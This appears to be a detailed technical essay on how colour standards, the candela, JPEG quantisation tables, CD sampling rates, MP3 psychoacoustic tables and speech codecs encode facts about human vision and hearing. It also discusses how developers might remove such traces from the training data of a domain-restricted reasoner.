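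Three colour channels are still only modest evidence that a standard's makers had three receptor types. If such makers would almost certainly choose three channels, and other makers would be equally likely to choose any number from one to five, the evidence favours three receptor types by 5 to 1, or about 2.3 bits.

The way stored numbers correspond to amounts of light is also ambiguous evidence about human vision. In the common sRGB format, a value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255 represents only about 22 per cent of the maximum light. The scale gives more values to dark shades, where people notice smaller differences. It also roughly compensates for the way old cathode-ray screens converted voltage into light, so a reader who worked out the scale could attribute it to the eye, the screen or both.

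### Brightness weights and screen spectra

Programs that turn a colour picture grey often contain this formula, in which R, G and B are amounts of light:

Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

Y is the brightness that the standard observer would see. Green contributes about ten times as much to it as blue. A reader who had only the formula would have reason to think that somebody's sense of brightness depends on wavelength, because adding up physical power would not need such unequal weights.

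Each weight depends on the eye's brightness curve, but also on the spectrum of one of the screen's lights and the colour that the screen treats as white. The American engineers who designed colour television in the 1950s used 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 because their screens had different red, green and blue lights. Many image files still use these older weights, although the screens they were chosen for are long gone.

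With measurements of a screen's three spectra, the reader could calculate the light that any stored colour produces. To learn anything about the cones, the reader would also need to know what the colour was supposed to match. Suppose a dataset pairs the spectrum b of a real object with the spectrum b′ that a well-calibrated screen emits in its place. Then R(b − b′) = 0 for each pair. With 31 wavelengths, there are 28 independent patterns that three cone types cannot detect, so 28 sufficiently different pairs would determine the cone curves up to the unknown 3 × 3 matrix. In the four-band example, one pair is enough.

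Brainard and Stockman report that as few as nine basic curves may describe daylight reflected from natural surfaces. Differences between such light and a screen's imitation of it could then supply at most nine of the 28 patterns, however many photographs the dataset contained. Lasers and fluorescent lamps, whose light has narrow peaks, would be more informative than a large number of natural scenes.

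### The candela

The International System of Units also includes a unit based on human vision, the candela, which measures luminous intensity. *Standards for the SI Base Units*, from the National Metrology Institute of Japan, describes it as the system's only psychophysical quantity. Its definition fixes the luminous efficacy of 540-terahertz light (540 × 10¹² cycles per second) at exactly 683 lumens per watt. Lumens measure light by how bright it looks to people rather than by its power, which is measured in watts.

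The International Bureau of Weights and Measures' *Mise en pratique for the definition of the candela* (2021) notes that the definition uses strictly physical terms and covers only one frequency. The CIE's V(λ) curve extends it to other frequencies. The curve has a maximum of 1 at 555 nanometres and falls towards zero on either side. One watt of green light at the peak gives 683 lumens, while one watt of red light at 650 nanometres, where the curve is at about 0.107, gives 73.

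A reader can therefore learn very little about the eye from the definition alone, because it specifies a frequency but not the fact that people are most sensitive near it. The digits are mostly historical. Laboratories had earlier realised the unit with a candle, a gas lamp and glowing platinum, and 683 kept the new candela close to the old one. The frequency of 540 terahertz corresponds to 555.017 nanometres in air, slightly off the eye's peak sensitivity, presumably because the committee preferred a round number in base ten.

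Lamp data are much more revealing. If a catalogue lists a lamp's spectrum P and its output in lumens, the two are related by

lumens = 683 × Σ V(λ)P(λ),

where the sum covers all the wavelengths and P(λ) is the power in each step. V is the only unknown. In steps of 10 nanometres from 360 to 830 it has 48 values, so 48 lamps with sufficiently different spectra would determine the whole curve. A reader could recover this description of human sight without a single sentence about eyes, although it would also inherit the curve's weakness at short wavelengths.

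### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG is the most familiar lossy format for photographs. *The JPEG Still Picture Compression Standard* (Wallace, 1991) lists medical images and newspaper pictures among the uses JPEG's designers had in mind. A typical encoder works in four steps before it packs the results into a file.

First, it separates brightness from colour, which loses almost no information. It uses the weights from 1950s television to calculate a brightness value Y for each point, then stores scaled versions of the differences B − Y and R − Y.

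Second, it reduces the resolution of the two colour channels. If it averages them over pairs of neighbouring points, each pair needs two brightness values and one value for each colour channel, or four numbers instead of six. People rarely notice, because they see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness.

Third, the encoder divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes every block as a sum of 64 striped and chequered patterns, from a completely flat one to the finest that fits. The cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern the block contains:

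S(u,v) = ¼ C(u)C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ s(x,y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here s(x,y) is the value at column x and row y, both numbered from 0 to 7, and u and v set how fine the pattern is in each direction. C is 1/√2 when its argument is zero, and 1 otherwise. Apart from rounding, this step is also reversible.

The encoder discards most detail in the fourth step, quantisation. It divides each coefficient S by a step size Q from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by Q. The JPEG standard, ISO/IEC (1993), gives two example tables. Their top rows, for patterns that vary only from left to right, are as follows.

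| Cycles across the block | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 | 2½ | 3 | 3½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness step | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| Colour step | 17 | 18 | 24 | 47 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Suppose a brightness block has two coefficients of 27, one for a pattern with one cycle across the block and one for a pattern with three and a half. The encoder divides the first by its step size, 10, and rounds 2.7 to 3, which the decoder restores as 30. The encoder divides the second by 61 and rounds 0.44 to 0, so the fine stripes vanish. The largest possible rounding error is half a step, or 5 for the first coefficient and 30.5 for the second.

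Colour loses much more detail than brightness. The designers made the colour tables for channels with half the horizontal resolution, so a colour block covers 16 columns of the original picture. Its two-cycle stripes are as wide as the one-cycle stripes in a brightness block, but the rounding step is 99 for colour and 10 for brightness.

An engineer who wanted only to minimise the average squared error for a given file size would use about the same step for every pattern when compression is light. A reader could work that out mathematically and infer that the unequal steps reflect someone's judgement about which errors matter, as well as storage limits. Since fine stripes and colour differences get the coarsest steps, it would be natural to suppose that the intended viewers had limited eyesight.

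The table is usually available even when the documentation isn't. Watson notes in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* that JPEG doesn't prescribe a table, so each file has to carry its own. Tables also appear in source code. FFmpeg, a widely used video program, lists both example tables in *jpegquanttables.c*, under a comment that mentions "good" and "very good" quality but not eyes.

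### Why viewing distance matters

To turn the table into facts about eyesight, a reader has to know how large the patterns looked. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree of visual angle, which depends on the size of the screen's points and the viewer's distance. Ahumada and Watson give the conversion for a pattern with indices m and n:

f = (1/2N) √((m/Wₓ)² + (n/Wᵧ)²)

N is the width of a block, 8, and Wₓ and Wᵧ are the horizontal and vertical spacing between points, in degrees. The smallest brightness step in the top row is for one full cycle across the block, where m = 2 and n = 0, so f = 1/(8Wₓ).

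If 32 points fit into one degree of visual angle, this pattern has 4 cycles per degree, which is close to where human vision is most sensitive to contrast. At twice the viewing distance, 64 points fit into a degree and the same pattern has 8 cycles. The table would therefore suit eyes twice as sharp equally well at twice the distance. Viewing distance plays the same part here as stiffness did in titotal's blade of grass, and examining more JPEG files wouldn't help separate it from sharpness. The passage that introduces the example tables doesn't state a distance either.

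*A visual detection model for DCT coefficient quantization* also accounts for the screen's brightness, stray light and the shape of its pixels. A reader would need all of these to recover absolute thresholds.

The overall scale is also uncertain because the published numbers combine what people can see with how much damage the designers would accept. Watson shows that a designer who wanted to keep every individual error invisible would set each step to twice the smallest visible coefficient. According to ISO/IEC, the example steps have to be halved before the result is usually almost indistinguishable from the original. Many programs also multiply the whole table by a quality setting. This preserves the ratios between steps, apart from rounding, so the shape of the sensitivity curve can be inferred more reliably than its height.

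Custom tables bring in the picture as well as the viewer. A strong pattern makes a weak, similar one harder to see, much as a loud sound can hide a quiet one. Watson models this by replacing a threshold t with

max(t, |c|ʷ t¹⁻ʷ),

where c is the coefficient already present and w is typically about 0.7. For a threshold of 10 and a coefficient of 100, the new threshold is 100⁰·⁷ × 10⁰·³, or about 50. His method uses this to calculate a separate table for each image, so two of its tables may differ because the photographs do, even if the same person looks at both.

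Other designers have based their quantization tables on different vision research. Robidoux, in *JPEG quantization table*, uses a separate study of human vision and JPEG. Comparing different tables made for the same species helps a reader see which features are stable. But if most encoders just scale the example table, a reader will find few others to compare.

### Contrast sensitivity in neural networks

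The table's shape might have been predictable, since it roughly follows the human contrast sensitivity function, which describes how faint stripes can be before people stop seeing them. For brightness, sensitivity is highest for stripes of medium width and falls for broader and finer ones. For colour, it stays high for broad stripes and falls as they become finer.

In the early 1990s the physicist Joseph Atick and colleagues proposed that this shape follows from the need to clean up the blurred, noisy image on the retina. Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested the idea in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021), using autoencoders, neural networks that take in an image and reconstruct it. They blurred natural images as the human eye does, added noise like that of human cones and trained networks to recover the originals. To measure sensitivity, they gave the trained networks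 images of faint stripes and divided the output contrast by the input contrast.

The best network reproduced the human curves with a typical error of 11 per cent of the maximum sensitivity. Networks trained only to correct for coloured lighting, or to compress an image through a narrow layer and reconstruct it, did not develop human-like curves. Deeper networks cleaned the images better, but their curves were less human-like.

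This supports the idea that the curve's shape can be partly predicted from the statistics of natural scenes and the defects of an eye. But Li and colleagues used human optics, cones and noise levels. A reasoner that knew nothing about people would have to guess these, and its predicted curve would depend on those guesses.

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, examined 240 networks that other researchers had trained. They added a simple classifier to each, taught it to pick the image with more contrast, and tested it on stripes. Networks trained for many purposes, including object recognition, showed human-like sensitivity curves for both brightness and colour. Those trained on simpler tasks, such as removing noise, matched the human curves most closely. Autoencoding was one of these simpler tasks, which fits poorly with the finding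 of Li and colleagues that reconstruction alone was not enough. The two groups may disagree because they measured sensitivity in different ways.

A later comparison, *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. It ran nine kinds of test on 45 large image models. Some, such as Meta's DINOv2, resembled human vision in several respects, while others showed little resemblance. The models' responses to contrast often varied irregularly with the fineness of the pattern. They came closest to human vision in masking, where one pattern hides another.

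The training images make all such results harder to interpret. Large photograph collections consist mostly of three-channel JPEG files, so human vision has already influenced which details survive. A network trained on them could acquire human-like sensitivity from natural scenes, the compression, or both. Training the same network on uncompressed spectral images would help separate these explanations.

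### Colour in text

Text also carries some information about human colour vision. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared language models' internal representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The models had learned only from text, yet colours that look similar to people tended to have similar representations. The match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. Abdou and colleagues thought a perfect match unlikely, because much besides perception affects how people use colour words.

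*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) extended the comparison to almost a million colour descriptions. The correspondence held for simple colour names but was much weaker for the subjective or abstract descriptions people often use.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were. The colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel, which places violet next to red even though their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. The two colours look similar because of how people process the responses of their cones, so the models had learned a feature of human perception from human text.

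Text seems to convey some kinds of perception better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models matched people best on abstract qualities, less well on sensory ones, and worst on those connected with movement. Models also trained on images did better on visual qualities.

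None of these models was a domain-restricted reasoner, since their training text was full of descriptions of sunsets, paint and clothes. Chemistry papers also describe solutions as blue and precipitates as yellow, and often print the absorption spectra of the same substances. If chemists call two substances with quite different spectra the same yellow, the pair is a rough colour match. Enough such pairs would provide some of the information that Wright got from his ten observers.

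### Removing the eye from the data

Developers who wanted to hide evidence of human colour vision could replace photographs with hyperspectral images, which record a full spectrum at every point. Recording from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10 would give 31 values per point, which take about ten times as much space as the three in an ordinary photograph. That range would itself be evidence of what the makers' eyes can see, so the camera would also need to record ultraviolet and infrared. Recording from 300 to 1,100 nanometres in the same steps would take 81 values per point, or 27 times the space of an ordinary photograph.

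Brainard and Stockman describe a method that needs less storage. Weighted sums of about four basic curves approximate the reflectance of many surfaces, so an image could store four weights for each point and the curves only once. The change might even help chemistry and materials science, because a spectrum can distinguish substances that look the same.

It would not help with pictures that already exist. A program can estimate a spectrum for each stored colour, but it can't determine whether the original was the flat light or the uneven one. If it builds its estimates from three basic curves, every spectrum in the converted dataset will be a mixture of those three, and a reader that counts the independent patterns will immediately find three. Developers could instead multiply all the colours by a secret invertible 3 × 3 matrix, which would disguise the screen's primaries and the brightness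 weights with very little computation, but would still leave three channels.

JPEG compression leaves marks that survive conversion to another format. Repeating the cosine transform on the same blocks of a decoded photograph gives coefficients that cluster around multiples of the original rounding steps, and Kendall's quantogram could recover step sizes such as 10 and 61 from them. Adding random noise of up to half a step would blur the clusters, but for a step of 61 it would also introduce a typical error of 61/√12, or about 18, into the coefficients for fine patterns, which are mostly close to zero, and make the picture grainy.

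New images can be stored without JPEG compression, though lossless files are usually several times larger. Lumens are easier to remove, since developers could convert every lamp's output to watts at each wavelength. A system trained on the converted data could still design an efficient lamp for growing lettuce. For a reading lamp, engineers would have to supply V(λ) after the system had finished, or choose among its designs themselves.

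## Audio sampling rates and sound compression

Sound formats contain measurements of human hearing, much as JPEG contains measurements of sight, but they also owe a good deal to televisions and telephones. An audio file's sampling rate is the number of measurements of the sound wave it stores per second. For most recorded music the rate is 44,100, a number that comes from a theorem, the range of the human ear and the video recorders of the 1970s.

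### Twice the highest frequency

Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, proved that if a sound has no frequencies above W hertz (cycles per second), measurements taken every 1/(2W) seconds capture it completely. Intuitively, such a sound can't change much in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency. The proof uses the sound's spectrum, which gives the strength and timing of each frequency. Since the spectrum is zero outside a known range, a Fourier series (a sum of regular waves) can describe it within that range. The coefficients of the series turn out to be the measurements themselves, up to a constant factor, so the measurements determine the spectrum and the spectrum determines the sound. The recovered wave is

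f(t) = Σ xₙ sin(π(2Wt − n)) / (π(2Wt − n)),

where xₙ is the nth measurement. Each term equals xₙ at its own moment of measurement and zero at all the others.

Sampling too slowly makes different sounds indistinguishable. At 40,000 measurements per second, a tone of 25,000 hertz gives the same numbers as one of 15,000 hertz, so engineers have to filter out everything above 20,000 hertz before they sample.

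The sampling principle does not depend on who is listening. *The Establishment of Sampling as a Scientific Principle* (Ferreira and Higgins, 2011) names five engineers who contributed to it between 1928 and 1949, almost independently. Makers with quite different hearing would probably discover it too.

Designers choose W, the highest frequency a recording must capture, based on human hearing. Kohlrausch (2007), in *The perceptual basis for audio compression*, puts the highest frequencies people can hear at about 18,000 to 20,000 hertz. If W is 20,000 hertz, the theoretical minimum is 40,000 measurements per second, twice that limit. In practice, the rate must be somewhat higher, because no physical filter can pass 20,000 hertz untouched and block 20,001.

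### Sound on video tape

Two-channel sound with 16 bits per sample takes about 1.4 million bits per second at the compact disc's sampling rate. In the late 1970s, video recorders were the only widely available machines that could store that much data. Engineers built adaptors that turned the samples into black and white dots on a television picture, with three samples from each channel on every line.

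European television showed 50 fields (half-pictures) per second, and 294 lines of each were usable for sound. Black-and-white television in America and Japan showed 60 fields with 245 usable lines. Both give the same rate:

3 × 294 × 50 = 44,100

3 × 245 × 60 = 44,100

Each line holds three measurements and each field has a whole number of lines, so a rate that suits both systems must be a multiple of 900. Only eight multiples, from 40,500 to 46,800, lie between the 40,000 measurements per second needed to cover human hearing and the 46,875 that European television could carry if every line held sound. The lowest left too little room for the filter and the highest needed lines reserved for synchronisation, which made 44,100 the highest workable rate.

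American colour television ran slightly slower, at about 59.94 fields per second, which gives 44,056 samples per second. Immink, one of the Philips and Sony engineers who designed the compact disc, recalls in *The CD Story* (1998) that they had equipment for only these two rates. They chose 44,100 because it was easier to remember.

Human hearing therefore explains why the rate is above 40,000, filters explain the margin, and television explains most of the rest. If all eight rates were equally likely, it would take three bits of information to pick one, and those bits concern television and filters, not hearing. Immink's *Shannon, Beethoven, and the Compact Disc* (2007) notes that digital audio equipment in 1978 used rates from 32,000 to 50,000, although engineers had designed all of it for human listeners. Philips's own prototype ran at 44,300, according to Dutch Audio Classics' *The six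 meetings Philips Sony 1979 1980 The Start of Digital Audio*. StereoNET's *Inside Track* mentions a Sony recorder of 1970 that ran at 47,250, exactly three times the 15,750 lines that black-and-white television drew each second in Japan, so its timing may also have come from television.

The 16 bits have two competing explanations. Each extra bit lowers the rounding noise by about 6 decibels. The decibel is a logarithmic unit of loudness, and 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power. Sixteen bits put the noise nearly 100 decibels below the loudest sound on the disc, and Kohlrausch says the goal was to make it too faint to hear. Immink stresses the role of computer tape, which stored data in eight-bit bytes, so early experimenters found eight bits too few and 14 wasteful. Philips argued for 14 bits at first because it had already developed a 14-bit converter. A reader couldn't tell from the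 number 16 alone how much of the choice was due to human hearing and how much to computer storage.

Documentation would help explain the makers' choices, but some of it is unreliable. Philips's website said the CD's playing time was chosen to fit a slow 1951 performance of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, which lasted 74 minutes, onto one side. Immink, who attended the meetings, doubts this. A Philips subsidiary had a factory ready to make discs 115 millimetres wide, and in his account Sony pressed for 120 to take away that advantage. The video tapes that carried recordings to the factory ran for only 72 minutes, so the 1951 performance did not fit on a single disc until 1988.

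### Other rates

Halving the sampling rate is a poor way to estimate hearing, as other common rates show.

| Measurements per second | Apparent limit of hearing | Main reason for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4,000 Hz | Telephone engineers kept only the frequencies that listeners need to follow speech |
| 48,000 | 24,000 Hz | It divides evenly by film's 24 frames per second and converts easily from the 32,000 that broadcasters already used |
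| 96,000 | 48,000 Hz | Doubling 48,000 allows gentler filters and leaves room for editing |
| 192,000 | 96,000 Hz | Studios doubled the rate again |

A reader might conclude from the first row that people can't hear the top octave of birdsong. The third row's limit would be about right for a dog, and the last row's for some bats.

The sampling rates of scientific data are an even less reliable guide to human hearing, because scientists choose a rate to suit whatever they are measuring. Many seismometers take 100 measurements per second, while recorders for bat calls take several hundred thousand. A file's contents are better evidence of what humans hear than its sampling rate. Music stored at 96,000 measurements per second often contains little sound above 20,000 hertz, partly because manufacturers design most microphones for human listeners.

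A file header also gives the sampling rate as 44,100 without defining a second. A reader that didn't know how long a second was could work out that music has about five and a half times as many measurements as telephone speech in the same period, but not the highest pitch that either can hold. A physics text that defined the second by the vibrations of caesium atoms would solve this.

### The faintest audible sound

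MP3, the sound part of a 1990s video standard, contains much more detailed evidence about human hearing. It typically stores music in about a tenth of the space it takes on a compact disc. Like JPEG, it does this by rounding some components more coarsely than others, and the hard part is deciding where people won't hear the rounding.

People can't hear any sound below the threshold in quiet, which varies with frequency. A common approximation, from the acoustician Ernst Terhardt, is

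T(f) = 3.64f⁻⁰·⁸ − 6.5e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001f⁴,

where f is the frequency in thousands of hertz and T is in decibels. Zero decibels is close to the faintest 1,000-hertz tone that a young person with good hearing can detect. The formula gives a threshold of 23 decibels at 100 hertz, −5 at 3,300 and 66 at 16,000. At 20,000 it gives 160, far louder than anyone could bear, so the upper limit of hearing is a steep slope and not a sharp edge.

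The dip near 3,300 hertz is evidence of anatomy. A tube closed at one end resonates at the frequency whose wavelength is four times its length. For sound travelling at 340 metres per second, 3,300 hertz corresponds to a tube of

340 / (4 × 3,300) ≈ 0.026 metres,

or 2.6 centimetres, and the human ear canal is about that long. A reader that knew acoustics could suggest such a tube as one explanation, although the formula alone wouldn't rule out a resonance elsewhere in the ear, or nerves that simply respond best to that pitch.

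The example encoder in ISO's *Coding of Moving Pictures and Associated Audio for Digital Storage Media* (1991), a draft of the MP3 standard, uses a table instead of a formula for the hearing threshold. For short stretches of sound at the compact disc's sampling rate, the threshold per frequency component is about 500 times higher in power at the bottom of the frequency range than where the threshold is lowest, and about 1,000 times higher at the top. These are ratios because an audio file doesn't set how loudly it will be played, so the encoder's designers had to assume a volume setting, just as JPEG's designers had to assume a viewing distance.

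### Masking

Most of the savings come from masking, the failure to hear a quiet sound because a louder one is near it in pitch or time. According to Kohlrausch, noise becomes inaudible once it is about 6 decibels below music in the same frequency range, and a gap of 10 decibels is more than enough. Each bit lowers the noise by 6 decibels, so about two bits per measurement would be enough, instead of 16, if the encoder could keep the noise 10 decibels below the music at every frequency.

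It can't do this with one setting, because masking works mainly within a narrow range of frequencies. The inner ear behaves like a row of overlapping filters, each tuned to a different pitch. A loud sound hides noise that reaches the same filters and has less effect on noise at more distant frequencies. Hearing researchers call the width of such a range a critical band.

Kohlrausch reports that people can notice gaps of 2 to 3 milliseconds in steady noise, but also add up faint sounds over several hundred milliseconds. If an encoder used only long blocks of sound, the rounding noise from a drum stroke would spread over the whole block, and listeners would hear a hiss before the drum. Using only short blocks would avoid this but separate pitches poorly. MP3 switches between two block lengths, and its example encoder uses the shorter one when an estimate of the information needed rises above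 a set level, as it does at the start of a drum stroke.

### How an MP3 encoder spends its bits

Brandenburg's *MP3 and AAC Explained* describes a typical encoder that splits the sound into 32 frequency bands and each of these into 18 finer ones, which gives 576 "lines". At 44,100 measurements per second, the lines cover frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, so each is 22,050/576, or about 38 hertz, wide.

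A psychoacoustic model, a set of rules for predicting masking, estimates how much noise people would tolerate. In ISO's example, the model adds up the energy in each small range of frequencies, then spreads it to neighbouring ranges to imitate the overlap between the ear's filters. It also measures how predictable the sound is from one block to the next, because a steady tone hides noise less well than noise hides a tone. It then calculates a masking threshold for each range, which can't fall below the threshold in quiet.

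In a hypothetical example, one band contains music at 70 decibels and has a threshold of 58. The noise must be 12 decibels below the music, so the band needs about two bits per line. The next band contains a faint sound at 45 decibels, but the loud music in the first band masks it by raising the threshold there to 50. Nobody would hear the faint sound, so the encoder doesn't need to use any bits for it.

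However, the whole file has a limited number of bits. ISO gives the example of one channel at 64,000 bits per second with 48,000 measurements per second. After headers, this leaves an average of 684 bits for each set of 576 lines, or about 1.2 bits per line. The encoder stays within the limit by using two nested loops. The inner loop makes the rounding coarser until the numbers fit. The outer loop compares the noise in each band with that band's threshold. If a band is too noisy, the encoder multiplies its values by a larger scalefactor, so that rounding damages them less, and runs the inner loop again. The encoder keeps bits left over from easy passages in reserve for harder ones.

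Brandenburg warns that the two loops can work against each other forever if the bit budget is too small, so encoders have rules for stopping early. A file at a low bit rate may therefore contain a lot of audible noise, and a reader who took all its rounding as evidence of what people can't hear would underestimate human hearing.

In the last step, the encoder replaces the rounded numbers with codes of different lengths. In one of ISO's tables, the code for a pair of zeros is one bit long, and the longest codes are 19 bits. An n-bit code is efficient for values that occur about once in 2ⁿ times, so the tables show how common the designers expected different values to be. They reveal little about the ear directly, since anyone recording sounds that fade at high frequencies would also expect many zeros.

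### What every decoder must contain

The psychoacoustic model is optional in MP3. ISO leaves the encoding method open and offers its models only as information, so anyone may write a better encoder. Brandenburg says a lot of further work has gone into the psychoacoustic model. A decoder never needs to predict masking, because it multiplies the stored numbers back to their proper size.

To do so it must know which lines share a scalefactor, and this information is compulsory. Decoder source code therefore contains a table of band boundaries. DragonFly BSD, an operating system, includes one for 44,100 measurements per second. It divides the 576 lines into 22 bands, and from the lowest to the highest their widths in lines are:

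4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 34, 42, 50, 54, 76, 158.

FastLED, a library for controlling lights, includes a decoder with the same table, and a comment beside it labels the entries critical bands. A reader could compare three of the widths with critical bands that the acoustician Eberhard Zwicker published in 1961.

| Lines | Frequencies | Width in MP3 | Width of nearest measured critical band |
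|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 153 Hz | 153 Hz | 100 Hz |
| 44 to 52 | 1,684 to 1,991 Hz | 306 Hz | 280 Hz |
| 134 to 162 | 5,130 to 6,202 Hz | 1,072 Hz | 1,100 Hz |

The match is good in the middle of the range and poor at the bottom. Someone without Zwicker's measurements could still see the pattern. The lowest bands have equal widths, while from line 36 to line 418 each boundary is about 1.2 times the one before. That suggests a listener who distinguishes low pitches by a fixed number of hertz and higher ones by a fixed ratio. (Whether a theorist could have predicted this is a separate matter.)

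Other tables in the same code help show which choices came from human hearing and which from engineering. For short blocks, the encoder uses 192 lines, each about 115 hertz wide. The lowest band is again four lines wide, which is now 459 hertz. If its width had been based on hearing, it would have stayed roughly the same in hertz, not in lines. The four-line minimum is more likely a compromise, since every extra band needs its own scalefactor, which takes up space.

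The boundary below the top band, by contrast, stays at nearly the same frequency at both sampling rates. At 44,100 measurements per second it falls at line 418, which is 16,002 hertz. At 48,000 the lines are wider, and the boundary moves to line 384, which is exactly 16,000 hertz. The designers evidently cared about that frequency. The top band has no scalefactor of its own, and according to *Exact frequency boundaries values of mp3 scalefactor bands*, a forum discussion, many encoders discard the band when bits are scarce. Sounds above 16,000 hertz may therefore have mattered little to the makers. The upper limit of most people's hearing lies between this boundary and the compact disc's limit of 22,050 hertz.

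The decoder doesn't contain the masking rules, but MP3 files contain evidence of them. A reader can use the stored values and scalefactors to calculate how strong the sound was in each band and how coarsely the encoder rounded it. By comparing many files, the reader could estimate how the rounding in one band depended on the sound in the next, which would approximate the encoder's model of masking. But apart from what the recordings themselves reveal, even a large set of files can show no more about hearing than the encoder's settings reflect.

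Stereo sound suggests that people have two ears, although two channels might only mean that the makers liked two loudspeakers, and cinema formats have six. In the MP3 standard, ISO describes an optional method that, at high frequencies, keeps only the relative loudness of the left and right channels and discards the finer differences between them. That would make sense if listeners located high-pitched sounds mainly by comparing their loudness on each side.

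### Codecs that describe a voice

A codec is a method of encoding and decoding a signal. Speech codecs save space by exploiting the limits of both human hearing and the human voice. Shannon pointed out both opportunities in 1949. The ear ignores some differences between sounds, such as small shifts in the timing of their components. Human vocal organs can produce only a small part of all possible sounds, so a system that carries only speech needs fewer numbers to represent it.

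GSM full-rate, the original codec of Europe's digital mobile phones, shows how this works. It takes 8,000 measurements per second and divides them into frames of 160, or 20 milliseconds, during which the mouth hardly changes shape. For each frame it predicts every measurement from the previous eight:

sₙ ≈ a₁sₙ₋₁ + a₂sₙ₋₂ + … + a₈sₙ₋₈.

The eight coefficients describe the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth. The codec then stores a coarse version of whatever the predictions miss. It needs 260 bits per frame, or 13,000 per second, while an ordinary digital telephone line uses 64,000.

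Mathematically, a predictor with eight coefficients is equivalent to a chain of eight short tubes of different widths, each as long as the distance sound travels in half the time between measurements. The total length is

8 × 340 / (2 × 8,000) = 0.17 metres,

and 17 centimetres is about the distance from an adult man's vocal cords to his lips. A reader that knew the physics of pipes could calculate this from the codec alone. It should not trust the result very far, because engineers also chose the number of coefficients to save bits. Many later telephone codecs use ten, partly to allow for effects at the vocal cords and lips, and the same calculation would then give 21 centimetres.

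GSM also records the pitch of the voice. Vowels repeat at regular intervals as the vocal cords open and close, so the codec looks for an earlier stretch of sound that resembles the current one and stores how many measurements ago it occurred. This lag ranges from 40 to 120. At 8,000 measurements per second, a lag of 120 means 8,000/120, or about 67 repetitions per second, and a lag of 40 means 200. These limits might suggest that human voices range from 67 to 200 hertz.

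The lower figure is reasonable for a deep male voice, but many women and nearly all children speak above 200 hertz. But the minimum lag exists because the codec processes sound in pieces of 40 measurements, and a shorter lag would require the decoder to copy sound it hadn't yet produced. A voice at 250 hertz repeats every 32 measurements, which is too short, but the codec can use a lag of 64 and copy from two cycles back.

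No such constraint explains the maximum lag of 120. The format gives the lag seven bits, enough for 128 values, but uses only 81. Using them all would have raised the maximum to 167, or 48 hertz, so stopping at 120 looks like a judgement about how low people speak. A reader that saw only the lags in stored calls might treat both the minimum and the maximum as facts about the larynx. It would have to understand how the decoder works to see that the two limits were set for different reasons.

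### Neural codecs

*Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio* (Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues) describes the usual music codec as a bank of filters followed by rounding and coding, all controlled by a model of human hearing. Neural codecs replace most of these components with networks trained on recordings. Google's SoundStream (2021) and Meta's EnCodec (2022) established the approach. Speech systems such as Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio (2025) and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS (2026) use such codecs to turn speech into short lists of codes that a language model can process.

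In a typical neural codec, one network turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The codec replaces the list with the closest entry in a learned codebook, matches the remaining difference to an entry in a second codebook, and so on. Another network turns the chosen entries back into sound. One version of EnCodec does this 75 times per second with eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each. Each entry takes 10 bits to specify, so the codec uses 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits per second, less than half as many as GSM.

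These decoders spread whatever they have learned about ears and voices over millions of network weights, with no table of critical bands or range of pitch lags, and the codes can't be interpreted without those weights. A reader with only the codes would therefore learn less than one with an MP3 file. With the decoder as well, the reader could learn more than MP3 would reveal, by feeding in chosen codes and studying the output. A decoder trained on speech, for example, would probably turn even random codes into something like babble.

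Designers still put some knowledge of hearing in by hand. During training, many neural codecs compare the original and reconstructed sounds on the mel scale, which comes from listening experiments of the 1930s on how people judge pitch. In a common version of the scale,

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700),

where f is in hertz. Steps that are equal in m are about seven times as wide at 5,000 hertz as at 100, so the network pays a higher price for a small misplacement of low frequencies than of high ones. The formula belongs to the training program, and a developer who released only the weights would leave it out. But its influence on the weights would remain, mixed with that of the recordings.

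This makes the influence of human hearing harder to remove. Developers can delete a list of 23 band boundaries from source code, but no one can identify the weights that encode this influence. To remove it, developers would have to exclude the whole codec and everything stored with it.

### Re-encoding sound

For older formats, developers could decode every recording and store the plain measurements, which would remove the scalefactors, band tables and pitch lags. A thousand hours of stereo music takes about 58 gigabytes as MP3 at 128,000 bits per second and 635 gigabytes as plain measurements at the CD rate. Lossless compression would save roughly half of the extra space.

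Decoding does not restore what the encoder discarded. Files that began as MP3 often have nothing above 16,000 hertz, and a user in the forum discussion asked whether such a sharp cut-off shows that a supposedly uncompressed recording is a decoded MP3. The cut-off suggests that it is, but other equipment can produce the same effect. If someone split the sound into the same blocks the encoder used, the values would also cluster around the encoder's rounding steps, as they do in a decoded JPEG photograph.

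Converting recordings from 44,100 measurements per second to 65,536, a power of two, would remove the trace of television from the rate itself and increase the size of uncompressed files by only about half. The converted recordings would still have no sound above 22,050 hertz, so a reader could recover half of the old rate from the point where the sound stops. Developers could hide that point by removing all sound above a random frequency in each recording, say between 5,000 and 15,000 hertz, but they would lose real sound.

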